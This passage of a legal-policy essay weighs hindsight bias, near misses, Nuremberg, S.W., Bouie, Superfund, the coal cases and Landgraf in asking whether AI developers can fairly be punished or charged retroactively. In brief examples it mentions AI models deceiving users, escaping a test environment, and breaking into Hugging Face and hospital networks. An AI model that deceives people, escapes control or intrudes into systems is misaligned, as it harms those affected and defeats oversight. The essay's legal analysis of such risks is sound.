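Knowing an outcome can also improve people's judgment. Lempert gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after a launch in cold weather. People probably estimated the danger of such a launch much more accurately after the explosion than before it.

Some invented figures show how learning differs from bias. Suppose developers release a million AI models, and 1,000 of them have a hidden fault with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The other 999,000 are sound, and nobody can tell which models are faulty. On average there will be 100 catastrophes, so each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

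Suppose that half of the faulty models and 1% of the sound ones show a small, visible failure before anything worse happens. The failure then appears in 500 faulty models and 9,990 sound ones, or 10,490 in all. A model that shows it therefore has a 4.8% chance of being faulty (500 ÷ 10,490). Multiplying this by the 10% chance of catastrophe gives a risk of about 0.48%, some 48 times the risk at release.

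Someone deciding whether a model that has failed should stay on the market ought to use the higher figure, and doing so is not biased. The mistake is to think that the developer faced a risk of 0.48% when it released the model. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) similarly describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view of the world. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* discusses experiments in which the bias appeared alongside better estimates of new cases. The jurors who learn most from a failure may therefore also most overestimate what the developer could have known.

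Punishment should depend on the risk of 1 in 10,000, because that was the risk the developer chose to take. All million developers took the same risk. The 10,490 whose models failed were no more reckless than the rest, and 9,990 of them had released a sound model. In Weil's example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people came to $1 billion of expected harm. Using 0.48% instead would raise that to about $48 billion.

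Lempert likewise argues that punishment should follow the risk as it appeared beforehand, and that hindsight is more of a problem for punishment than for managing future risks. *Reply to Richard Lempert*, by Hastie and Viscusi, answers that deterrence is the only coherent and practical reason for punitive damages. But even a court that cares only about deterrence has no reason to start from 0.48%, because a developer can respond only to risks it can recognise before release. Weil's formula, on the reading that best fits his aim, already raises the award to make up for releases that never fail, so a jury that put 0.48% into it would overcharge the developer by a factor of 48.

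A court can fairly judge the release by the higher figure, about 0.48%, if proper testing would have produced the same failure beforehand. If the model deceives its users within an hour of ordinary use, for example, a careful developer would have seen this in testing and known that the risk was this high. If it deceives people only after months of unusual use that no sensible test would have copied, the court should keep to 1 in 10,000. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that outcomes can be evidence of the earlier risk and criticises courts for handling them inconsistently.

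Hindsight can still mislead jurors about the testing, because the test that would have caught a failure looks obvious once they know how the model failed. Better evidence that the developer should have run the test would be that other developers already ran it or that the developer's own staff had asked for it. Punitive damages would still require evidence that the developer knew what it was risking. If the developer sees the failure and keeps selling the model, that is a new decision, and the risk is then 0.48%.

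Similarly, Weil told AXRP that jurors can "update" on how a system failed but should not "over-update", since the developer did not know that it would fail in that way. In the example, jurors would over-update if they used 0.48% without asking whether a reasonable test would have revealed the failure.

### Which way would a near miss push the jury?

The flood and derailment experiments concerned accidents that had happened, but Weil's punitive damages depend on the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Jurors in a near-miss trial know that only a small failure occurred, so they might underestimate that probability.

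Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) say in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that earlier near misses are one reason people are often unprepared for hurricanes and other known hazards. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about past failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option.

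People also judge a decision more kindly when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Jurors who react this way might reason that an AI system that failed without terrible consequences cannot have been very dangerous. The developer's lawyers would encourage this reasoning by arguing that the safeguards had worked. The victims' lawyers would describe the same event as a near disaster, which could make the jurors overestimate the danger instead.

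The German judges' answers give a hint about which error is more likely. Knowing the outcome made them think that the particular harm had been more foreseeable, but not that some kind of harm had been. The researchers warned that the two groups might have understood the vaguer question differently. If hindsight mainly affects judgments about the event that happened, jurors in an AI case could judge the small failure too harshly and still estimate the risk of catastrophe fairly, or even too low. This is a guess, because none of these experiments asked mock jurors about a catastrophe that a smaller failure might have become.

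The same error can affect developers. Engineers who have seen a model escape its test environment without doing harm may conclude that escapes are harmless. A court could still find them negligent, because a reasonable engineer would have investigated. But if they sincerely felt reassured, they could deny that they were reckless, which would give them a partial defence against punishment.

### Do the errors cancel out?

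Weil's defence of erratic juries works only if their errors are not biased in one direction. Kamin and Rachlinski had already pointed out that the theory that liability deters carelessness assumes courts make random errors, while errors from hindsight mostly run in one direction. If jurors overestimated the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion as judges' estimates rose in the railway study, from 20% to 36%, a developer that ought to pay $1 billion would pay $1.8 billion on average, however many trials were held.

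Companies that expect biased verdicts will change their behaviour. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou use an economic model to show that auditors would probably take more care than is worthwhile. Capping their liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, would generally not solve the problem. An AI developer in the same position might delay a useful model for tests that cost more than they are worth.

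Biases other than hindsight also affect jury awards. Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues (2002), in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, report experiments with more than 600 mock juries. Discussion tended to raise awards instead of moderating them, and the amount the plaintiff asked for influenced the result. Under Weil's scheme, plaintiffs could ask for billions. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, found that people awarded more when the company was larger and when the plaintiff had suffered more. In an AI near miss, the large size of the leading developers would tend to raise awards, while the small harm would tend to lower them.

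Lempert offers a defence of high awards that he calls speculative. Many people with good claims never sue, or settle for too little, so excessive awards in the few cases that reach a verdict might bring companies' total payments closer to what they ought to pay. Even if this is true, it is unfair to the defendant, which pays for harm that other companies did.

The experiments therefore contradict Weil's assumption for accidents that have happened, but they did not test it for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. They also suggest a better way to use juries. Kahneman and colleagues found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, but disagreed widely about how much money the defendant should pay. A legislature could publish a table that converts ratings of conduct into dollars, and ask jurors only to rate the developer's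 conduct. Hindsight could still bias the ratings, but developers would know before release how much each rating would cost them.

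## Nuremberg and marital rape: punishment without an earlier written law

A legislature that publishes a table of penalties gives notice only to developers who act afterwards. To punish an earlier release, a prosecutor would have to argue that punishment can be fair without a prior written rule. Courts have occasionally accepted that argument, most famously at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany in 1945 and 1946.

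### Crimes against peace

In August 1945 the Allies wrote a charter for the Nuremberg trial that made it a crime to plan or wage a war of aggression. On 19 November, the day before the trial opened, the defence lawyers jointly objected in the International Military Tribunal's *Motion Adopted by All Defense Counsel* (1945). They agreed that the world wanted to punish people who start unjust wars, and that this ought to become law, but denied that it was law yet. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had condemned states for using force but had never sought to put their statesmen, generals or industrialists on trial. Papers Past's *Defence Questions Legality*, a contemporary newspaper report, adds that the lawyers wanted an opinion from recognised experts on international law. The judges rejected the motion on 21 November because the charter did not allow challenges to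 their jurisdiction.

The Nuremberg judges returned to the objection about retroactive punishment in their final judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces. The defence had argued that before the war no state had made aggression a crime, and that nobody had defined it, fixed a penalty or set up a court to try it. The judges replied that the ban on retroactive punishment is a principle of justice and does not limit what states may do. Someone who attacks neighbouring countries in breach of treaties "must know that he is doing wrong", they wrote, so it would be unjust to let him go unpunished. They added that at least some of the defendants must have known of the treaties, given their positions in the government. The most important treaty was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and many other nations renounced war.

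The Kellogg-Briand Pact made aggressive war illegal for states but set no punishment for individuals. Similarly, a company that breaks a contract acts unlawfully, but its directors do not expect to go to prison. The Nuremberg judges answered that the Hague Convention of 1907 had banned certain methods of warfare without mentioning punishment, and that courts had punished soldiers for using them anyway. But those soldiers could have learned from earlier trials that they risked punishment, whereas no international court had ever tried a leader for starting a war. The judges may have recognized this problem, since they sentenced nobody to death for crimes against peace alone.

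Hans Ehard, the head of Bavaria's government, thought that the trial had not applied existing law but still praised it as a guide for the future. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, wrote in *Nuremberg in Retrospect* that critics like Ehard could not condemn the trial by past standards without commending it by future ones. Ehard's view is consistent, because a rule can be unfair to the first aggressor punished under it and still be a good rule for the next, who would have notice of it. According to Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law*, the United Nations General Assembly unanimously affirmed the trial's principles in December 1946.

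A later tribunal, whose judgment appears in the Mazal Library, extended the reasoning to war crimes and crimes against humanity. International law develops largely through decisions, and the judges thought that applying the ban on retroactivity to those decisions would have been "to strangle that law at birth". In another trial, defence lawyers quoted by the Mazal Library objected that the first tribunal had judged leaders of a state, while their clients were private persons. AI developers are private too, and no treaty specifies which risks they may take. But they usually know more about the dangers of their models than any government official.

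### Hart, Fuller and the informers

After the war, German courts also tried ordinary people who had used Nazi law against their enemies. In 1944 a soldier on a short visit home criticised Hitler to his wife. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him, and a military court sentenced him to death. The authorities sent him back to the front instead of executing him. In 1949 prosecutors charged the wife with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, an offence under the German code of 1871. She replied that his remarks had been a crime under Nazi statutes.

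In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher Hart believed that the court had convicted her by declaring a Nazi statute void because the statute offended the conscience of decent people. He thought this was dishonest. The Germans had to choose between letting her go free and sacrificing the principle against retroactive punishment. If they chose to punish her, Hart wanted them to pass an openly retroactive statute and admit that they were sacrificing that principle.

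Hart was criticising the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, Radbruch (1946) argued that judges should normally apply even unjust statutes, because people need to be able to rely on the law. But he held that a statute must give way when its injustice becomes intolerable, and that one that deliberately betrays equality is not law at all. He saw the danger of letting individual judges apply this idea, so he wanted only higher courts or legislatures to invalidate statutes.

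Radbruch also looked for ways to punish informers under the old criminal code. A clerk named Puttfarken had reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer, and the Nazis had executed the merchant. Radbruch argued that if Puttfarken had meant to cause the merchant's death, he had committed murder through the court, so punishing him required no new crime.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller defended the German courts against Hart. He pointed out that a retroactive statute would also have to treat the Nazi laws as void, so the dispute was partly about whether judges or legislators should do the "dirty work". He also doubted that the Nazi laws deserved the respect Hart gave them. One of the statutes the wife relied on punished only public remarks, but Nazi courts routinely applied it to private ones. The courts also could not wait long for a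 new statute, because the victims' families might have taken revenge.

Even so, Fuller said that he and Radbruch would also have preferred a retroactive statute, though for a different reason from Hart's. He wanted to mark a break with the Nazi past and keep the exceptional work of dealing with it separate from the courts' normal business.

The real case involved less retroactivity than Hart thought. Dyzenhaus, in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, explains that the 1949 court convicted the wife without declaring the Nazi statutes void. It reasoned that she had no duty to report her husband and had used the military court to get rid of him. In a similar case in 1952, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that the military judges had themselves broken German law by treating a conversation between spouses as public and passing a grossly disproportionate sentence. Dyzenhaus finds the 1949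 court's reasoning rather contrived, which gives some support to Hart's complaint about candour.

That complaint also applies to AI. The U.S. Constitution bars legislatures from openly criminalizing releases after the fact, so prosecutors have a reason to present new standards as old ones. Judges should be suspicious if a prosecutor says that "reasonable care" always required a test that no developer was running at the time.

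### A husband's conviction for rape

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) shows how far judges can change the law without breaching the ban on retroactive punishment. On 18 September 1990 an Englishman's wife told him their marriage was over, and he threw her out of the house. When she came back that evening, he had sex with her, and she told the police that he had raped her at knifepoint.

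English judges had long accepted a statement by Sir Matthew Hale, published in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because she had consented by marrying him. In March 1991, the Court of Appeal declared that this immunity no longer existed. A month later, the judge in the trial of another man, S.W., followed that decision. The jury convicted S.W., and he received five years in prison.

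The husband complained that the courts had made his conduct criminal after the event. The European Court unanimously disagreed, because judges may develop an offence gradually in ways that people could foresee. English courts had been making exceptions to husbands' immunity since 1949, for example after a court order for separation. The European Court thought the immunity's complete removal was reasonably foreseeable by September 1990. The Court also said that rape is so plainly debasing that convicting a husband of it could not be the arbitrary punishment that Article 7 exists to prevent.

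The claim about foreseeability is the weaker part of the decision. In 1984 an official committee had recommended keeping the immunity, and Parliament had passed up chances to abolish it. In a paper completed the day before the attack, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed abolition but said that the immunity was still generally accepted. After the attack, three English judges considered the question before the Court of Appeal did, and two upheld the immunity. A lawyer consulted on 18 September could have said only that the law might soon change.

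Still, it is hard to feel sorry for S.W. If he had asked that lawyer whether he could force his wife to have sex, knowing the answer would have served no legitimate interest. The plain wrongness of the act seems to have made up for some uncertainty about the law.

### A sit-in and a stabbing

American courts apply a similar test, and the prosecution in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) failed it. In March 1960, two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore. The store welcomed Black customers everywhere else and had no sign excluding them from the restaurant. The students refused to leave when the manager asked, and police arrested them.

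The state convicted the students under a law against entering land after the owner had forbidden it. Nobody had forbidden them to enter, but South Carolina's highest court decided that the law also covered people who stayed after the owner told them to leave. No South Carolina court had read the law that way in 95 years. Two months after the sit-in, the legislature passed a new law against refusing to leave, which suggests it did not think the old one covered that.

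The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions, holding that a court may not apply a new reading of a criminal law to past conduct if the reading is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. Justice William Brennan wrote that a narrow, precise statute can be more misleading than a vague one, because people can at least see that a vague statute may apply to them but have no reason to worry about conduct that a precise one does not mention. He thought the rule was especially important when, as in this case, the conduct was not immoral. Three justices dissented because they believed nobody could have thought the law allowed people to stay on someone's property against the owner's wishes.

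Brennan's point about precise statutes would help OpenAI if a court stretched the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on intentional access to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). Rogers stabbed James Bowdery, who died about 15 months later. Under an old common law rule, a killing was not murder unless the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld Rogers's murder conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because medical progress had made the rule obsolete and most jurisdictions that had recently reconsidered it had dropped it. Tennessee's courts had mentioned the rule only three times in reported cases and had never used it to decide one.

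Justice Scalia, one of four dissenters, objected that a warning that the law might change is different from a warning about what the law is. His objection applies equally to *S.W.* If courts ignored this objection, every company that followed debates about law reform would have to obey proposals as well as laws. But Rogers could not plausibly have relied on Bowdery taking more than a year to die, so the decision did not upset any reasonable plan.

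### Applying the cases to AI

| Case | Was the act plainly wrong? | What did earlier law suggest? | Did the defendant know the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg | Yes, attacking other countries | Treaties renounced war but set no penalties | Yes | Convictions |
| The German informer | Yes, using a court to remove a husband | Unlawful deprivation of liberty was already a crime | Yes | Conviction |
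| *S.W.* | Yes, forced sex | Courts had been narrowing the immunity since 1949 | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| *Rogers* | Yes, stabbing | The rule was obsolete and little used | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| *Bouie* | No, sitting in a restaurant | 95 years of cases pointed the other way | There was little danger to know about | Convictions reversed |

Where courts allowed punishment, the act was plainly wrong, the defendant knew what harm it could do, and earlier law pointed at least roughly towards punishment. Outside Nuremberg, the basic crimes of rape, murder and unlawful deprivation of liberty also existed already, and the courts only rejected an excuse for them.

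Knowledge is the easiest condition to show for AI, since leading developers have published warnings about their own technology. But those warnings are not notice of what the law punishes. Brennan similarly called it irrelevant that the students in *Bouie* testified they had intended to be arrested, because fair warning has to come from the law and not from what a defendant expects.

The trend in the law helps a prosecutor less. A lawyer could reasonably have predicted stricter rules from the state laws on reporting serious incidents, but not what chance of catastrophe a court would later treat as criminal. English courts, by contrast, had already convicted some husbands of raping their wives before 1990.

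Prosecutors might do better to charge an existing crime. Many American states punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death, and applying such a law to an AI release would be closer to *S.W.* than to Nuremberg. But recklessness requires an unjustified risk, so prosecutors would still have to show that the developer was wrong to take it.

### Is a small risk of mass death plainly wrong?

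In Weil's example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A company that deliberately killed 8,000 people for money would commit a monstrous crime, and it may seem strange to excuse another company that accepts the same number of expected deaths. Most of the people at risk never agreed to the risk and will receive little of the profit. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, a loss the figure of 8,000 doesn't include.

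The developer could answer that societies allow many useful activities that kill people. Governments let companies sell cars, for example, even though crashes kill more than a million people a year. If a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives, releasing it would, on average, save more people alive today than it would kill. Someone might still think the release wrong because the model, unlike a car, could end the human race. But if a person has to estimate probabilities and benefits before judging an act, the act is not obviously wrong in the way that rape is.

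Government permission does not settle whether later punishment is fair. Nazi Germany's leaders had their own government's permission to invade Poland, and English law in effect gave husbands permission to rape their wives. However, the Nuremberg defendants had helped to run the government that gave the permission, and the Law Commission reported in 1990 that it could find hardly anyone who still defended the reasoning behind the husbands' immunity. In 2026, by contrast, many people defended the development of powerful AI, as did elected governments that used it themselves. Their support is good evidence that the risk was not plainly unacceptable, unless developers gained that support by hiding what they knew.

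Disagreement among experts is harder to assess. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge expect it to collapse, its owner should not open it merely because the other half think it is safe. An owner who opens it anyway should perhaps have to compensate anyone who gets hurt. But the disagreement is a poor argument for punishing the owner without an earlier law, because half of the qualified engineers would have made the same decision.

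A developer could not rely on that disagreement if it did not itself believe the reassuring estimates. Suppose Larkmoor's executives privately put the chance of human extinction at 1 in 20, tell the government it is 1 in a million, and release the model. Their own estimate implies 400 million expected deaths, and almost anyone would call the release plainly wrong. But lying to the government about the risk would probably already be a crime, so prosecutors could charge the executives with that without having to argue that the release itself was wrong.

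## Superfund, coal and failed banks: how legislatures have dealt with past risk-taking

A developer that told the truth and broke no law may still have taken a risk that a legislature later finds unacceptable. The legislature can then make the developer pay for the consequences, raise the penalty for what it did, or make the same conduct a crime in future. Congress made companies pay for old chemical waste and coal dust, and raised the penalties for workplace discrimination. The British Parliament created a new crime after the bank failures of 2008.

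### The drums on the Denney farm

In July 1971 a shift supervisor at a disinfectant factory in Verona, Missouri, offered to get rid of drums of chemical waste on a nearby farm. NEPACCO, which ran the factory, agreed, and about 85 drums went into a trench. NEPACCO sold its assets in 1974. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency received an anonymous tip, and the following spring it found the drums badly deteriorated and the site contaminated with dioxin.

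Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980. It allows the government to clean up a dangerous site and recover the cost from the site's past and present owners and from companies that sent waste there. A company can be liable even if it was careful. If the harm can't be divided among several companies, each is liable for the whole cost.

NEPACCO and two of its officers argued that they had done nothing negligent or illegal in 1971, but a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, ruled against them in *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co* (1986). The judges accepted that Superfund does not expressly say it is retroactive. But they noted that its liability section uses the past tense, covering anyone who "owned" a site or "arranged" for disposal, and reasoned that a law about abandoned dumps could achieve little unless it reached the people who had filled them.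 The law's start date of 11 December 1980 did not protect NEPACCO, because the court read it as the first day on which the government could sue.

The defendants also argued that Superfund punished them for failing to meet standards set after they had acted. The court disagreed, saying that a retroactive economic law satisfies due process if it has a legitimate purpose and uses rational means, and that it was rational to charge those who had created the dumps and profited from them.

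Other courts reached the same result. The chemical company Olin had agreed to pay to clean up part of its Alabama site, but a trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought Superfund did not cover dumping from before it was passed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *United States v. Olin Corp* (1997). Superfund had given former owners 180 days to report old waste or lose their defences, which would have made no sense if they had no liability to defend against. Congress had also limited claims for damage to natural resources from before the law, but put no such limit on cleanup costs.

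A company can be liable for far more than its share of the pollution. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Vertac Chemical Corporation* (2006), Hercules owed $119 million for an Arkansas site where it had made herbicides from 1961 to 1970. Uniroyal, a customer whose ingredient went into less than 1% of the site's production, was jointly liable with Hercules for $110 million. Uniroyal could claim 97.4% of that sum from Hercules, but if Hercules had been bankrupt, Uniroyal would have had to pay both shares.

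Such a charge very likely expresses some blame. In a 2001 case against the company Dico, the Eighth Circuit wrote that Superfund's cost provisions were meant to "make the guilty parties pay". The charge still differs from a fine because it can't exceed the cost of the cleanup, and taxpayers must cover that cost if the polluter doesn't.

### Why one coal charge survived and another fell

The Eighth Circuit based its due process reasoning largely on *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), a case about black lung. Coal dust causes this incurable disease, and the symptoms may appear only after a miner has left the mines. Laws passed in 1969 and 1972 required mine operators to pay benefits to disabled miners, up to $393.60 a month for a miner with several dependants. The operators accepted this for current and future workers but objected to paying for those who had left before the law existed,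 because the operators had acted lawfully and, at least in part, without knowing of the danger.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the charge as a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work. However, it said that reasons that justify a rule for the future may not justify a retroactive one, and that it would "hesitate to approve" this charge on any theory of deterrence or blame. The operators might not have known of the danger, and even if they had, they might have relied on a law under which they owed nothing.

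The Court also mentioned some older tax cases. In 1938 it had upheld a 1935 state tax on dividends received in 1933, reasoning that shareholders would have taken the dividends anyway. It had struck down retroactive taxes on gifts because the givers might have kept their money if they had known about the tax. By this reasoning, a retroactive charge is more unfair the more people would have changed their behaviour if they had known about it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to punish AI developers retroactively, because the usual argument for heavy penalties is that developers would have been more careful if they had expected to pay.

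In 1992 Congress passed the Coal Act to rescue the health benefits of retired miners and their dependants, more than 100,000 people according to a Justice Department brief. The act made Eastern Enterprises pay for over 1,000 retirees who had worked for it before 1966, although the company had stopped mining coal in 1965. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1998) ruled for the company by five votes to four.

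The five justices disagreed about the reason. Justice O'Connor and three others thought the act took Eastern's property without compensation. Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, quotes their test, under which a law may be unconstitutional if it places "severe retroactive liability" on a small group that could not have anticipated it, and the amount is far out of proportion to the group's past involvement. Justice Kennedy rejected the property argument but thought the act violated due process. Justice Thomas, who had joined O'Connor, added that he was willing to reconsider *Calder v. Bull* and apply the ban on ex post facto laws to civil cases. If the Court did so, even a law like Superfund might be struck down.

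The two coal cases differ most clearly in what the money was for. The operators in *Turner Elkhorn* had to pay for a disease caused by work in their mines, while Eastern had to pay for its former miners' health care whatever had made them ill. The industry's agreements did not explicitly promise lifetime benefits until 1974, nine years after Eastern left.

The dissenters thought Eastern had helped make that promise much earlier. According to Justice Breyer, the miners' union had accepted machines that eliminated many jobs, in return for what the miners believed was an assurance of continued benefits. In 1951 a trustee representing the mine owners had said the benefits covered pensioners "without limit as to duration". Breyer agreed that an unfair retroactive charge can violate due process, but he did not think this one was unfair, because Eastern had led the miners to expect the benefits.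 Similarly, an AI developer that has publicly promised to pay for any damage its models cause would find it hard to call a later charge for that damage a surprise.

Salibra (1999), a lawyer for Alcan, an aluminium company that had been a defendant in a Superfund case, argued that Eastern's victory should also protect some companies from Superfund. Courts have mostly rejected this argument. In the Dico case, the Eighth Circuit held that *Eastern* had not undone its own earlier decision, because a majority of the justices had not agreed on a reason for the result in *Eastern* and because Congress had meant Superfund to charge those who created the sites. Another appeals court upheld a charge on past users of uranium enrichment services because it found it reasonable to make past consumers pay for a past problem (decision published by Justia).

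### *Landgraf* and higher penalties for past acts

Barbara Landgraf operated a machine that made plastic bags at a factory in Texas. A coworker repeatedly harassed her, and she quit in January 1986. A court found that he had sexually harassed her but that the harassment had not been bad enough to justify resigning, so under the law at the time she received no money. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims of intentional discrimination to seek compensatory and punitive damages before a jury. She asked for a new trial under the new law.

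In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the new damages provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to conduct that predated the act. Under the Court's test, a judge first asks whether Congress has said which earlier events a statute covers. If it has not, the judge asks whether applying the statute to the past would take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for what they did, or add duties to completed transactions. If it would, the judge presumes that the statute does not apply to the past unless Congress clearly intended it to. The Court found no such intent in the 1991 act. A 1990 bill had expressly covered earlier cases, but the president vetoed it partly for that reason, and the 1991 act left that language out.

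The justices considered each part of the new law separately. The right to a jury is procedural, so by itself it could have applied to a later trial about old conduct. Compensation was harder to classify. Harassment was already unlawful, so employers could hardly claim they lacked notice, and Congress was trying to help victims rather than take revenge. But the new damages would still have increased what employers owed for past conduct, and companies plan around what they might owe. The presumption against retroactivity therefore applied, although Congress could have overcome it with clear language.

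Even a clearly worded statute might not be enough to impose punitive damages retroactively. The Court had constitutional doubts about doing so because punitive damages resemble criminal sentences in both name and rationale. Justice Stevens also warned that legislatures respond to political pressure and may use retroactive laws for retribution against unpopular groups. AI developers could easily become such a group after a frightening near miss.

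The Supreme Court has been suspicious of retroactive liability even when the sums were limited. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 capped compensatory and punitive damages together at $300,000 per person, even for the largest employers, and the Court still refused to apply those damages to earlier conduct.

### A crime for the next bankers

In 2008 the British government had to rescue several large banks, and it eventually spent £45.5 billion on shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland alone. Many people wanted the bankers responsible to go to prison. Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 made it a crime to ruin a bank recklessly, but only for the future. Prosecutors must prove that:

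- the defendant was a senior manager of a bank, a building society or a major investment firm
- the defendant took or agreed to a decision about how the institution should do business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it
- the defendant knew at the time that the decision might cause the institution to fail
- the defendant's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position
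- the decision did cause the institution to fail

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. An institution can count as having failed even if it never closes, for example if the Bank of England uses its special powers to sell it to a competitor.

The UK offence of making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail came into force on 7 March 2016. The bankers of 2008 had made their decisions years before, and applying a new crime to them would have breached Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The offence covers only decisions made since it came into force, so a reckless decision in 2015 would fall outside it even if the bank collapsed in 2017. Regulators could still punish earlier conduct under earlier rules. In 2012 they fined Peter Cummings, the former head of corporate lending at the failed bank HBOS, £500,000 and banned him from the industry.

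No prosecution under section 36 is publicly known. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the best known of them, Silicon Valley Bank UK, failed in March 2023 after its American parent collapsed. The parliamentary commission that proposed the offence expected convictions to be difficult to secure, but hoped the threat of prosecution would make senior bankers more careful.

Section 36 gives bankers notice of the crime and its sentence, but its standard, conduct "far below" what is reasonable, is still open-ended. It is easier to apply to banking, where regulators have published detailed rules for decades, than to the release of a new kind of AI model.

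A legislature could copy the offence for AI executives by replacing the failure of a bank with a catastrophe. But the requirement that the executive was aware of the risk would exclude almost nobody, because leading developers have publicly warned of it. The offence would also not cover near misses, because it requires the catastrophe to happen. If the legislature dropped that requirement, a conviction would depend almost entirely on whether the executive's conduct fell "far below" the standard, and jurors would judge this knowing that something had gone wrong. Making it a crime to approve a release without a specified test would be fairer, because an executive could check beforehand whether the company had run the test.

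### The dates of training, release and harm

Suppose Larkmoor, the hypothetical AI company, trains a model in 2026 and releases it in 2027. In 2028 the model breaks into several hospitals' networks and does $20 million of damage without shutting the hospitals down. In 2029 Congress passes an AI safety act.

The act can probably make Larkmoor pay the $20 million if it clearly says so. The hospitals lost the money, Larkmoor's own model caused the loss, and the payment matches the damage, so this case is much closer to *Turner Elkhorn* than to *Eastern*. Congress could also make OpenAI pay what Hugging Face spent investigating the July 2026 break-in, a cost that tort law may not cover.

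Charging Larkmoor another $81 billion for the deaths its model might have caused is different, because nobody has suffered that loss and there is no cost to spread. That leaves deterrence and blame as reasons for the charge, and the Supreme Court hesitated to accept those in *Turner Elkhorn*. The charge would also look much like the one the Court struck down in *Eastern*, because it would be severe, fall on a handful of companies and far exceed the damage. Even if Larkmoor anticipated a disaster, it could not have anticipated a law that made it pay for one that never happened. If Congress called the money punitive damages, the charge would also raise the constitutional question from *Landgraf*. Congress could not apply a new criminal law to Larkmoor's release.

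The act would also affect companies whose models had not yet done any harm. Whether it treats them fairly depends on how far each had got by 2029:

| Before the act took effect, the company had | What it can still do | Compensation for later harm | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model | Test it, change it or not release it | Fair | Fair for a careless release, retroactive for careless training |
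| Trained and released it | Withdraw or repair it, if the company still controls it | Probably valid if the act clearly covers earlier releases | Fair only for keeping the model available |
| Trained and released it, and the harm had happened | Help to repair the damage | Fair for harm still to come, if the company can still prevent it | Retroactive for everything already done |

Courts have disagreed about which date decides whether a law is retroactive. In *United States v. Stringfellow*, as summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter, the court looked at when the defendants had dumped their waste and held that Superfund was retroactive even though the waste still had effects in the present. In another decision, summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court thought that Superfund was not retroactive in the constitutional sense, because it imposed liability for present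 conditions. A 2029 act that makes a company pay for harm done in 2030 by a 2027 release would be retroactive on the first view but not on the second.

The first view is better for punishment, because in 2027 the company could not take account of a law that did not yet exist. The choice matters less for compensation, because a clear statute can usually apply to past conduct. State legislatures may have less freedom than Congress to legislate retroactively. New Hampshire's constitution, for example, prohibits retrospective civil laws as well as criminal ones.

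OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An act that covered only models released after 2029 would miss a similar accident in 2030 if the developer had never released the model. An act that regulates testing should therefore apply based on the date of the test. The date of training is a poor choice for most purposes because it would exempt an old model that a company released carelessly years later. It makes sense only for duties about training itself, such as keeping records of the data, because a company cannot go back and perform them.

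Legislators should specify the date from which conduct is covered. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but a start date alone may not settle which earlier conduct a law covers, as the NEPACCO case shows. Legislators should also allow some time between passing a law and enforcing it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, but its customers may need months to replace it. A company that let anyone download its model can't recall the copies, so even a long delay would not help it avoid a penalty for leaving them in use. The law could fairly require that company to warn users or publish a fix, and punish it if it refused.

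## AI bills and laws of 2025 and 2026: what standard they give developers in advance

Under negligence law, an AI developer may learn exactly how much care it owed only when a jury decides that it took too little. Fathom, an American group that promotes expert bodies to check AI systems, objects that courts settle the standard of care only after someone has been hurt, and that the judges and jurors who decide are not experts. It sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a company's choice of tests and safeguards was reasonable ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then, it says, AI will have changed so much that other companies will probably learn nothing from the verdict about the care they owe.

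That last point undermines a common defence of judge-made law, that a decision which surprises the first defendant at least gives later ones notice. A verdict about which test a developer should have run in 2026 may be useless by 2036, though a ruling that companies must not hide a failed test would last much longer.

### The Roundup verdict

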